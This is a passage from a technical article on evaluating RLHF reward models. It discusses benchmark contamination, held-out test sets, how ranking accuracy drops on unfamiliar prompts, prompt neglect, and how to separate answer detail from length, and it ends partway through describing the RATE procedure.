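NVIDIA also measured how much the procedure misses. It altered questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of short science questions, and Terminal-Bench, a set of longer computing tasks, in 13 ways. It then mixed them with unaltered questions from similar benchmarks and counted how many altered questions the methods traced to their source.

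| Alteration | Found, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Found, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Problem restated more generally | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

These figures combine n-grams, embeddings and the judge. On Terminal-Bench, n-grams alone found only 26.3 percent of the altered questions, while the judge alone found 87.5 percent. The judge wrongly flagged one of the 12,763 unaltered questions. Results were worse on the short questions, a concern for reward models because many everyday prompts are even shorter. In real use, the judge also checks only the pairs shortlisted by methods that need less compute, so it cannot catch a copy those methods miss.

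The real matches included a travel puzzle that reappeared in several languages in RLHF prompt collections, sometimes with a distance of 500 metres changed to 50. An n-gram search in English would miss the translations.

### The Skywork-Reward 80K case

Contamination does not always raise a score. In 2024 the maintainers of RewardBench told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in their training set, Skywork-Reward 80K, might overlap with the test. The language model Llama 3.1 405B had written the part of the set containing these prompts, and the maintainers suspected that it had been trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them.

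The maintainers' script, which searches for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, flagged 5,402 training prompts. The team removed the flagged pairs from the part of the data that Llama 3.1 405B had written, which left 445 flagged prompts, and then retrained both of its reward models. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 93.8 to 94.3. The scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated the original ones.

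The cleaned training set still overlapped with RewardBench. The number of flagged training prompts fell by 92 percent, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell only from 673 to 460. Many test prompts evidently had several matches, and one remaining match is enough to expose a prompt. The team also tried removing every matched pair and got almost identical scores, so the remaining matches probably don't explain the result.

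Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with the ones RewardBench measures. This is plausible because the pairs shared only their prompts with the benchmark, and their answers were labeled as chosen or rejected using ArmoRM's scores. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn ArmoRM's preferences on those prompts, which may not match the benchmark's labels.

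The explanation makes a prediction. If the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench in particular, removing them should help on RewardBench but not on other tests. If they were simply poor training data, removing them should help on most tests. The team's 2025 paper gives scores for the same models on six other benchmarks:

| Model | RewardBench, before and after cleaning | Average of six other benchmarks, before and after |
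|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 92.5 → 93.1 | 66.4 → 65.1 |
| 27 billion parameters | 93.8 → 94.3 | 66.6 → 67.4 |

The evidence does not settle which explanation is right, because the smaller model's results fit the team's explanation, while the larger model's results fit the idea that the removed pairs were poor data. Much of the smaller model's drop comes from one benchmark, RM-Bench, where its score fell from 71.8 to 64.7.

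Other differences between the two training runs could also explain gains this small. The cleaned set had about 77,000 pairs instead of 82,000, so the mix of tasks changed along with the overlap. The team used a small validation set, drawn from the cleaned data, to decide when to stop the retraining. The paper mentions early stopping only for the retrained models, so they may have stopped at a better point than the originals. It also reports only one score per model, so readers can't tell how much scores vary between identical runs.

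The team could also have tested whether a smaller dataset alone raises the score, by removing 5,000 unflagged pairs from the same source and retraining. Reporting accuracy separately for RewardBench prompts with and without a match would have helped too, because memorisation should mainly affect the matched prompts. An average over the whole benchmark can hide a fall in accuracy on those prompts if accuracy rises on the others.

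So overlapping prompts don't always inflate a score, but this case doesn't show that they are harmless. The same script found overlap in Preference 700K, another widely used training set, as well as Skywork. It flagged 15,349 prompts in Preference 700K, which matched 800 RewardBench prompts.

### Drawing prompts from expected use

A new prompt is still a poor test if the reward model will never have to score answers to anything like it. The tester should first specify which prompts the reward model will be used on. These are the prompts the policy will train on if the reward model guides reinforcement learning, or the prompts users send if it is used for best-of-N sampling.

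Public preference datasets are a convenient source of test prompts, but their mix of tasks may not suit the model being tested. In the 40-million-pair Skywork collection, information seeking and coding make up 73 percent of the prompts and creative writing only 4 percent, whereas almost half of InstructGPT's reward-model prompts asked for open-ended writing. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but a test drawn from the Skywork collection would probably contain too little writing to assess a model like InstructGPT's.

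If usage logs are available and users have agreed to their use, the best starting point is a random sample of prompts sent after the training data was collected. The tester then removes personal information and duplicates, and limits how many prompts one person can contribute. The InstructGPT team allowed at most 200 per person and dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another. Next, the tester runs the contamination checks, because a recent prompt can still repeat an old one. Without logs, the tester can write prompts from a list of expected tasks, but the result depends on how well that list matches real use.

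A random sample may contain too few prompts from a rare but important category. If medical questions are 5 percent of use, a sample of 400 prompts will contain about 20. The tester can sample more of them and correct for this afterwards by weighting each category's accuracy $a_k$ by its share of expected use $w_k$:

$$\text{overall accuracy}=\sum_k w_k a_k.$$

Suppose writing makes up 60 percent of use, practical questions 35 percent and medical questions 5 percent, and the reward model's accuracies on them are 70, 80 and 60 percent, respectively. Weighting each accuracy by its share of use gives 42 + 28 + 3 = 73 percent. A plain average gives 70 percent because it counts medical questions as a third of use.

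A test that compares detailed answers with vague ones should include prompts that call for short answers, such as yes-or-no questions and requests for one-line summaries. Real users send these too, and a reward model that favours detail on every prompt will make mistakes on them. Without them, the result applies only to prompts that call for detailed answers.

### When a test set stops being held out

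Developers who choose a reward model by its score on a test set can overestimate its accuracy, even if they never train on that set. Suppose they train 20 versions of a model, test each on the same 400 pairs and keep the best. If every version has a true accuracy of 75 percent, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores will average about 79 percent, but the chosen version will still get only 75 percent of new pairs right. The bias is smaller when the versions make similar mistakes, as they usually do if they share most of their training data.

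*Skywork-Reward* contains a mild case of selecting a model on the same benchmark used to measure it. The team trained its larger model with eight loss functions and compared the results on RewardBench. The standard Bradley–Terry loss came first with 93.8, which is also the score the paper reports for the finished model. Five of the eight scores lay within half a point of one another, so the choice probably added little. Further filtering of the training data later raised the score to 96.8, but the team held that version back, partly because it could not tell whether the gain was real or a sign of overfitting to the benchmark.

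Test results can also shape the training data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the team used a set of human-checked pairs to choose the best version of the model after each round. It then added pairs similar to those this version had ranked wrongly to the training data. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but accuracy on the human-checked pairs no longer estimates accuracy on new prompts. The team kept a separate human-labelled set for occasional checks, whose scores did not affect the process.

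The usual remedy is to divide the prompts into a training set, a development set and a final test set. Developers can consult the development set as often as they like, for example to compare loss functions or decide when to stop training. They use the final set once, after they have made all their choices. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* adds a fourth "confirmation" set, from which the researchers removed every prompt that occurred in the training, validation or test sets. If a poor result on the final set leads developers to change the model, that set becomes development data, and they need new prompts to test the changed model.

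## How ranking accuracy changes on unfamiliar prompts

Reward models usually rank answers less accurately when the test data differs in kind from their training data. How much accuracy they lose depends on what differs, and a model can also score lower on a new benchmark for reasons other than unfamiliar prompts.

In an early study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labellers on 66.5 percent of the news pairs, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9 percent). The task was still summarizing, though, and a good summary of an article has much in common with a good summary of a post.

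Pikus and colleagues tested OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model by separately corrupting words in the prompts (texts to be summarised) and the answers (the summaries). Accuracy fell in both cases, but further when they corrupted the summaries. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. Random words are an artificial kind of unfamiliarity, and this was only one model, but the result suggests that a reward model can rank many pairs correctly while making little use of the prompt.

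The same team tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the two scores alone, using the quantity $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. It detected corrupted answers more easily than corrupted prompts. But the quantity depends on the absolute level of the scores, which training on pairs does not determine, so a tester should check that it works on a particular reward model before relying on it.

### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were built

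Lambert and colleagues built the first version of RewardBench from 2,985 preference pairs in four sections, with most of the prompts taken from existing public evaluations:

| Section | Pairs | Typical contrast between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong language model's answer against a weaker one's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct answer against one that reads well but follows a slightly different instruction |
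| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a reference solution against one with an error |

The original overall score also included a fifth section of older preference test sets, at half weight. In June 2024 the top model, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall. Several models already ranked more than 98 percent of the Chat pairs correctly, so that section could no longer show which of those models was better.

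Malik and colleagues wanted RewardBench 2 to use prompts that had not appeared in other evaluations. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The team obtained these with the users' consent through a project called WildChat. It started with about 3,000 candidate prompts, checked them for overlap with 20 widely used evaluations, and removed weak ones by hand. Each prompt outside the Ties domain has one correct answer and three wrong ones.

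| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models both judge it accurate | Both judge them inaccurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right result | Reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | Handles the request as a rubric requires | Do not |
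| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt | Answer a subtly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally good answers | Incorrect answers |

The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts together count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

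The highest score in the paper is 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model. It scored 98.4 on Focus but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Google and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so these figures describe the field in 2025. The prompts are now public, so they may be in the training data of newer reward models.

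### What the 20-point drop mixes together

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, in the version retrained on cleaned data, fell from 94.3 to 75.3. Some of the drop may come from the new prompts, but several other things also changed between the two tests.

One possible reason for the Skywork model's 19-point drop is the change in scoring format, from choosing between two answers to choosing the best of four. A model that guesses would fall from 50 to 25 percent. For a better model, the drop depends on how its errors are spread across prompts. If the correct answer outscores each wrong answer 94.3 percent of the time, the model gets 5.7 percent of comparisons wrong. If those errors are concentrated on prompts where the model gets all three comparisons wrong, best-of-four accuracy is also 94.3 percent. If no prompt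 has more than one error, the model fails on 3 × 5.7 = 17.1 percent of prompts, and its accuracy is 82.9 percent. The change in format can therefore explain at most about 11 of the 19 points.

The other eight or more points could come from harder answers, new kinds of task or unfamiliar prompts. Some Chat examples in RewardBench pair an answer rated 10 out of 10 with one rated 1, which is easy to rank on any prompt. RewardBench 2 also added precise instruction following, where the Skywork model scored 37.5. Leaving out that domain raises the model's average by 7.6 points.

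To isolate the effect of new prompts, a tester would need to use the same language models to answer familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and the same rule to decide which answers are better. The unfamiliar prompts might still be harder for any reward model, so the tester would also need a second reward model trained on prompts of that kind. If the second model ranks 85 percent of the unfamiliar answer pairs correctly and the first ranks 75 percent, while the two do equally well on familiar pairs, prompt difficulty cannot explain the gap.

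### Why a reward model can neglect the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* how ordinary training can produce a reward model whose scores depend little on the prompt. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Almost no pair of answers appears again under a different prompt with the opposite label, so the model can lower its loss by learning what chosen answers tend to look like, without learning to judge whether an answer fits the prompt.

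They showed this on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, using two datasets it was trained on. When they replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset, the score gaps stayed centred near their original values.

To measure the effect, they treat each score as the sum of a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $\Delta(x)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ be the gap under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ is the number that satisfies

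$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta(x)-\Delta_{\text{free}})\big]=\tfrac12.$$

The average covers many prompts and gives more weight to those likely to have produced these two answers. Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ removes the model's average preference between the answers across these prompts. The left-hand side falls steadily as $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ rises, so a simple search can find $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ without training a second model.

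Suppose a reward model scores two answers, one about removing red wine from a shirt and one about removing candle wax from a tablecloth, under both questions:

| Prompt | Wine answer | Wax answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a shirt? | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| How do I get candle wax off a tablecloth? | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the two prompts have equal weight, the prompt-free gap is 1.7, halfway between 3.0 and 0.4. Each prompt moves the gap by 1.3 in the right direction. When the user asks about wax, that shift is too small to cancel the 1.7 gap in favor of the wine answer, so the model still ranks the wine answer first.

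A training experiment by Mao and colleagues shows how much less accurate a reward model can become when it neglects the prompt. They copied half the examples in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, swapped the labels in each copy, and added an instruction to be as short or as long as possible, whichever made the swapped labels right. A model that took the instruction into account could learn from both versions. With ordinary training, a small model scored 52.0 on RewardBench using the original data alone, but 46.4 with the copies added.

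Their remedy is to update the model mainly on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and to put the others back for possible use later. With the altered copies included, this brought the small model back up to 51.6. On 300,000 ordinary pairs, it raised the RewardBench accuracy of a model based on Llama 3 8B from 72 to 82 percent. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because choosing different pairs also changes what else the model learns. Splitting the reward into two parts that add up is also an assumption, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge it may not suit every reward model.

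Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. A large reconstruction error suggests that the answer has strayed from the prompt. Using this error as an extra signal when training the reward model raised its RewardBench accuracy from 83.2 to 86.8 percent.

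The error alone is a poor guide to quality, though. It was lower for the original answer than for a stylistic rewrite in up to 87.7 percent of cases, but it distinguished chosen from rejected answers only about as well as guessing. Both answers in a preference pair usually address the prompt, so staying on topic rarely decides which is better. The error can also be misleading on safety prompts, where a proper refusal may look off topic.

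### The prompt-swap test

A tester can check for prompt neglect without access to the model's training data or internal workings:

1. Choose two prompts and write one good answer to each, keeping the answers similar in length, tone and detail.
2. Score both answers under both prompts, which gives four scores.
3. Under each prompt, check whether the answer written for it scores higher.
4. Average the two gaps, always subtracting in the same order, to estimate the prompt-free part. Half the difference between the gaps estimates the prompt-related part.
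5. Repeat with many pairs of prompts and report the share of correct rankings.

A reward model that ignores the prompt ranks the two answers the same way under both prompts. The better answer is different for each prompt, so the model is right for only one of them, and its accuracy is exactly 50 percent if there are no ties. Favoring general qualities such as fluency cannot raise this figure.

A quicker version of the test is to rescore existing preference pairs under randomly chosen prompts and count how often the preference persists. This requires no new answers, but the result is harder to interpret. If two answers about basil are attached to a question about mortgages, neither is useful, so preferring the better-written one is not clearly a mistake. If preferences persist often, that is a reason to run the full test.

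The wine and wax answers are about different topics, and a reward model may detect that even if it misses finer requirements. A harder test uses prompts on the same topic that call for different kinds of answer, such as a technical explanation and an explanation for a child.

### RMGAP and prompts that call for different styles

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) builds a test on this principle from 1,097 prompts in public datasets. Language models answered each prompt in four styles, which varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read the four answers and wrote four new prompts, each with a different answer as the best fit. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one new prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. With two paraphrases of each new prompt, the test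 has 13,164 prompts.

As in the two-prompt test, a reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50 percent of pairs right. Its best-of-four accuracy would be 25 percent, because it would put the same answer first all four times. The best of the 24 model configurations were well above these levels but far from perfect:

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Same ranking under all three wordings |
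|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking four answers at once (generative) | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking four answers at once (generative) | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

The last column shows how often a model put all four answers in the same order for a prompt and its two paraphrases. This is a demanding standard, since four answers have 24 possible orders and even a swap between two wrong answers counts as a change. The two big generative models were as accurate as the small scalar model, but their full rankings changed far more often when the prompt was reworded.

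A model can rank answers consistently without ranking them correctly, since a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. The two implicit models kept the same ranking 56 and 59 percent of the time, about as often as the best scalar model, but they ranked only 54 and 55 percent of pairs correctly.

Some low scores may partly reflect ties, which Zhou and Li count as losses. A small generative model that rated answers one at a time got 43.8 percent of pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Language models wrote all the answers and tailored prompts, and people inspected only a fifth of the test items. RMGAP therefore gives good evidence about whether rankings respond to stated requirements, but weaker evidence about what real users would prefer.

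### Unfamiliar wording and implicit reward models

New wording in the answers can also cause errors, and some types of reward model are more prone to them than others. In the original RewardBench results, many implicit models did well on Chat pairs but poorly on the older preference test sets. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 DPO model scored 97.5 on Chat and 52.8 on the older sets. RM-Mistral-7B, a much smaller scalar model, scored 96.9 and 75.3. But these models had different training data, so the scores don't show that model type caused the difference.

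The matched comparison by Razin and colleagues avoids that problem, and their theory explains why implicit models depend more on particular words. In a scalar model, let $h$ be the vector that represents the prompt and answer. If training changes only the final scoring layer, one step on a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_c-h_r).$$

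The new answer's score rises if its vector points more towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. These vectors partly capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer usually has its score rise too.

An implicit model's score depends on the probability of the exact words, and making one opening word more probable takes probability away from the alternatives. If training favours "Yes, I agree", the score of "Absolutely, that's my view" can fall, even though the two answers mean the same thing.

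In a small experiment, the team wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained scalar and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both types ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the scalar models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 percent correctly, so they nearly always preferred the answer that disagreed.

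The results were less extreme with UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table gives averages over six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters:

| Test pairs | Scalar models | Implicit models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs with paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code pairs | 62.1% | 72.0% |

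The second row has the same prompts and labels as the first, so the scalar models' 8.7-point drop is mostly due to the change in wording, provided the rewriting preserved the differences in quality. This drop is a cleaner measure of transfer than the gap between two benchmarks. The third row changes the subject, answers and labels together, so the scalar models' lower accuracy there could be partly due to harder pairs.

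In the third row, implicit models beat scalar models by about 10 points on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work. This advantage did not appear when the models were trained on maths pairs, as both types were then close to guessing on general chat and code. So the evidence that implicit models transfer worse applies to new wording, not to new subjects in general.

Implicit models can learn to rank answers accurately without learning to write good ones, so the difficulty of writing good answers does not necessarily explain their weakness. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. Implicit models recognised correct routes in new puzzles with 99.3 percent accuracy, slightly better than scalar models, although they could not produce a single correct route.

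### Generative and scalar models on the same data

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, made a similar comparison between scalar and generative models. They trained both types from Llama 3.1 8B on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. The generative model reads both answers together and predicts the letter of the better one. The team's own model, GRAM, is a generative model with an extra training stage.

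| Model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Scalar with regularisation | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

Every model scored higher on the unfamiliar tests than on the familiar one. Unfamiliar data is very unlikely to have made the models better at ranking, so the unfamiliar tests probably have easier pairs or cleaner labels. Subtracting one benchmark score from another therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy these models lose on unfamiliar prompts.

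The basic scalar model beat the basic generative model by 2.5 points on familiar data but trailed it by 5.9 on RewardBench. The 2.5-point lead is uncertain by itself because the familiar test has only 1,000 pairs. But the pattern was the same for models based on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, where the scalar model led by 3.0 points on familiar data and trailed by 6.0 on RewardBench.

The team suggests that the scalar model overfits more easily because its loss provides a stronger and simpler signal. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since the generative model also differs in seeing both answers at once. Regularising the scalar model closed about half of the gap on RewardBench, so part of that gap comes from how developers train scalar models.

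GRAM first learns to write two different answers to each prompt, which requires no preference labels. It then learns to predict preferences with label smoothing, a method that treats each label as 90 percent certain. If $d$ is the difference between the model's internal scores for the two letters and $\epsilon$ is the assumed error rate, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(d)+\epsilon d.$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises large gaps between the two answers' scores. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the labelled answer a 90 percent probability, so training no longer pushes the model towards certainty. Label smoothing alone raised the generative model's RewardBench accuracy by only 0.7 points, so most of GRAM's gain depends on the first stage.

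A further experiment suggests that reward models can learn about a task without preference labels for it. After training on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, an ordinary reward model ranked 56.5 percent of test summaries correctly. GRAM reached 67.4 percent when the unlabelled data in its first training stage included no summaries, and 74.7 percent when that data consisted entirely of summaries. A test prompt can therefore be absent from the preference data but still belong to a kind of task the model has trained on.

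### A specialist test in Chinese law

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,331 preference pairs in Chinese. The tasks range from reciting statutes to predicting sentences and drafting indictments. About 30 language models wrote the answers, which were scored against legal rubrics, either by rules or by a commercial language model. Human annotators kept only the pairs whose ranking they agreed with. In a blind check of 5 percent of the pairs, people agreed with each other 79 percent of the time when ties were allowed.

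General language models used as judges were the most accurate, with Claude Opus 4.7 ranking 86.9 percent of the pairs correctly and GPT-5.5 ranking 83.7 percent. The best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 78.1 percent, and most of the other specially trained reward models fell between 63 and 71 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that preferences learned from general data transfer poorly to law.

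The paper's own figures support the narrower conclusion that general preference training seems to help a little with legal answers, but much less than a stronger base model does. The top judges are probably much larger than the specialised reward models, and among models built on the same base, the reward models mostly scored higher. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7 percent as an untrained judge, 2.4 points below the Skywork model built on it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4 percent, while three scalar models built on it scored 67.0, 68.9 and 70.9 percent.

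The test's prompts are legal, Chinese and often very long, so a weak score may reflect trouble with any of these. Legal knowledge alone was not enough, as LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, scored 74.7 percent, slightly below the general Qwen3-8B. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 reference answers raised its score from 86.9 to 91.8 percent, so some errors came from not knowing the correct answer.

### Testing where reward models disagree

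Most pairs in a random sample reveal little about which of two good reward models is better, because both rank them correctly. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore look for pairs on which two models disagree most. They rewrote prompts from six public benchmarks to make them more varied and complex, sampled 1,000 of them, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. For reward models A and B, they selected the pairs of answers with the largest value of

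$$\Big|\big[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)\big]-\big[s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|,$$

where $s$ is a score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset. If A prefers the first answer by 0.6 and B prefers the second by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9.

Ten reward models form 45 possible pairs. For each pair of models, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better answer in each of ten pairs of answers. This took 450 decisions, whereas judging every possible pair of answers would have taken 10,000. On a sample of 200 cases, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5 percent of the time. The final ranking changed little when the team repeated the process with different prompts and answers.

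The resulting order is very different from the one on RewardBench 2. The table adds results from RMGAP and LegalRewardBench where they exist for the same models:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP, pairwise | LegalRewardBench | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.0 | 70.9 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 70.0 | 78.1 | 37.6 |
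| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | – | – | 91.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 67.3 | – | 49.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.7 | – | 44.1 |

The top-scoring model on RewardBench 2 came last among the ten models on disputed pairs, behind even OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model from 2023. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overstate how robust some models are.

The agreement rate is closer to a model's win rate in the sharpest disagreements between two models than to its accuracy on ordinary pairs. The ten models' rates average 49.9 percent, as one would expect if the two models picked different answers in nearly every selected case, so that one was right and the other wrong. A reward model that is right on 90 percent of ordinary pairs could still be wrong in most of these cases if its few mistakes came with unusually large score gaps, so a rate of 24.9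 percent does not mean that the model ranks only a quarter of ordinary pairs correctly.

The rescaling also affects which cases the method selects, because the rescaling uses each model's highest and lowest scores across all prompts. Arbitrary offsets between prompts can widen that range, which makes a model's gaps within each prompt look small after rescaling. Dividing each model's gaps by their typical size within a prompt would avoid this problem.

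A tester could check whether the low-ranked models are really inaccurate by having the same judge label a random sample of pairs from the same pool. If Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B also did badly on that sample, this would support the claim that RewardBench 2 overstates its robustness. If it did well, its weakness would be limited to rare but large errors. Those could still matter in best-of-N sampling, where a single badly overrated answer can be selected over a good one.

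## Building answer pairs that separate detail from length

The detailed basil answer may have outscored the vague one only because it was longer. To tell which feature raises a reward model's score, a tester needs some pairs of equal length that differ in detail, and others with the same detail that differ in length.

### Definitions that two annotators can apply

People use "detailed" to mean both specific and long, so annotators need written definitions. A definition works if two annotators who apply it separately usually reach the same result. The table gives one possible set of definitions, applied to the two basil answers.

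| Property | What the annotator does | Detailed answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Counts the statements that help answer the question and that a reader could check or follow without guessing | 6 | 0 |
| Length | Counts the visible words | 45 | 21 |
| Completeness | Lists what the question requires before reading the answers, then counts how much of the list each answer covers | 2 of 2 (where to keep the basil, how to water it) | 0 of 2 |
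| Verbosity | Marks the words that could go without losing anything the user needs | Almost none | Almost all |

"Check on it regularly" doesn't count as specific because the reader has to guess what to check and how often. An answer can also be specific but incomplete, for example if it gives the exact depth of water but leaves out where to keep the basil.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, define vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. To label existing answers, they asked a language model one yes-or-no question about specificity and another about vagueness, so an answer that opens with generalities and then gets to the point can be labelled both specific and vague.

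NVIDIA's preference datasets have longer written criteria. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each answer's verbosity from 0 (as concise as possible) to 4 (particularly long or wordy), relative to what the user asked for. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, but adding a restatement and an explanation makes the answer verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore get different ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same scale, numbered from 1 to 5.

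Neither scale separates detail from padding. A very long answer gets the top rating whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". HelpSteer3 sorted annotators' reasons by keyword and put "detailed" under verbosity and "vague" under coherence, although the two are opposites. Both datasets also combine correctness and completeness in one rating, although annotators can tick separate boxes for false and missing information. A tester who borrows these criteria should add a rating for specificity and rate correctness and completeness separately.

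Definitions also need to be tested. The HelpSteer2 team measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on verbosity rose from 0.34 to 0.54 after the team clarified how the rules applied to difficult cases, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three ratings of each answer that agreed best. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.72, so verbosity remained harder to judge.

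### Three sources of answer pairs

The most realistic pairs are natural answers that people or language models gave to real prompts and that raters then compared. These answers have the same mixture of strengths and faults as those a reward model scores in use. But detail, length, accuracy and formatting all vary together, so the pairs can't show which of them decided a ranking.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's preference data. The chosen answer was longer in 58 percent of the test pairs. The model ranked 80.7 percent of those pairs correctly, but only 56.9 percent of the pairs in which the rejected answer was longer. Some of this gap probably reflects length bias. But people often prefer thorough answers, which tend to be long, so a sound reward model's scores might also rise with length.

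In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared language models' choices with people's, so they did not have to assume that extra length is worthless. GPT-4 agreed with people less often when they preferred the shorter answer. This is evidence that GPT-4 favours long answers more than people do, although the cause could still be something that tends to accompany length.

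A tester can instead have answers written for the test, for example by asking a language model for one specific and one vague answer of about 45 words each. This controls length and detail, and it produces combinations that are rare in natural data, such as a long answer with no useful content. But *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing ensures such answers match in other respects. They may give different advice or differ in tone. A model told to be vague may also write something emptier than any real assistant would.

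Rewriting one answer keeps the subject and most of the advice the same. Lu and colleagues, for example, tested for length bias by comparing two rewrites with the same content but different lengths. But the rewriter may also correct spelling, tidy the formatting or change the tone.

Summarising an answer removes detail along with words, so it is a poor way to separate detail from length. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to summarise detailed answers into concise ones. In the chat section, this shortened the correct answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40, which must have removed most of their detail.

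RM-Bench has correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on content should do well on all of them. One that relies on length or formatting will do well when the correct answer has the richer style and badly when the incorrect answer does. The benchmark therefore separates correctness from style, but not detail from length.

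Rewrites are the best source of main pairs for a test of specificity because they isolate that feature most effectively. A smaller set of natural pairs can then show whether the result holds for answers that people actually receive.

### The RATE procedure

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, measures how much a property of an answer changes a reward model's score. Applied to specificity, it has six steps:

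1. Collect prompts with answers, and label each answer specific or vague.
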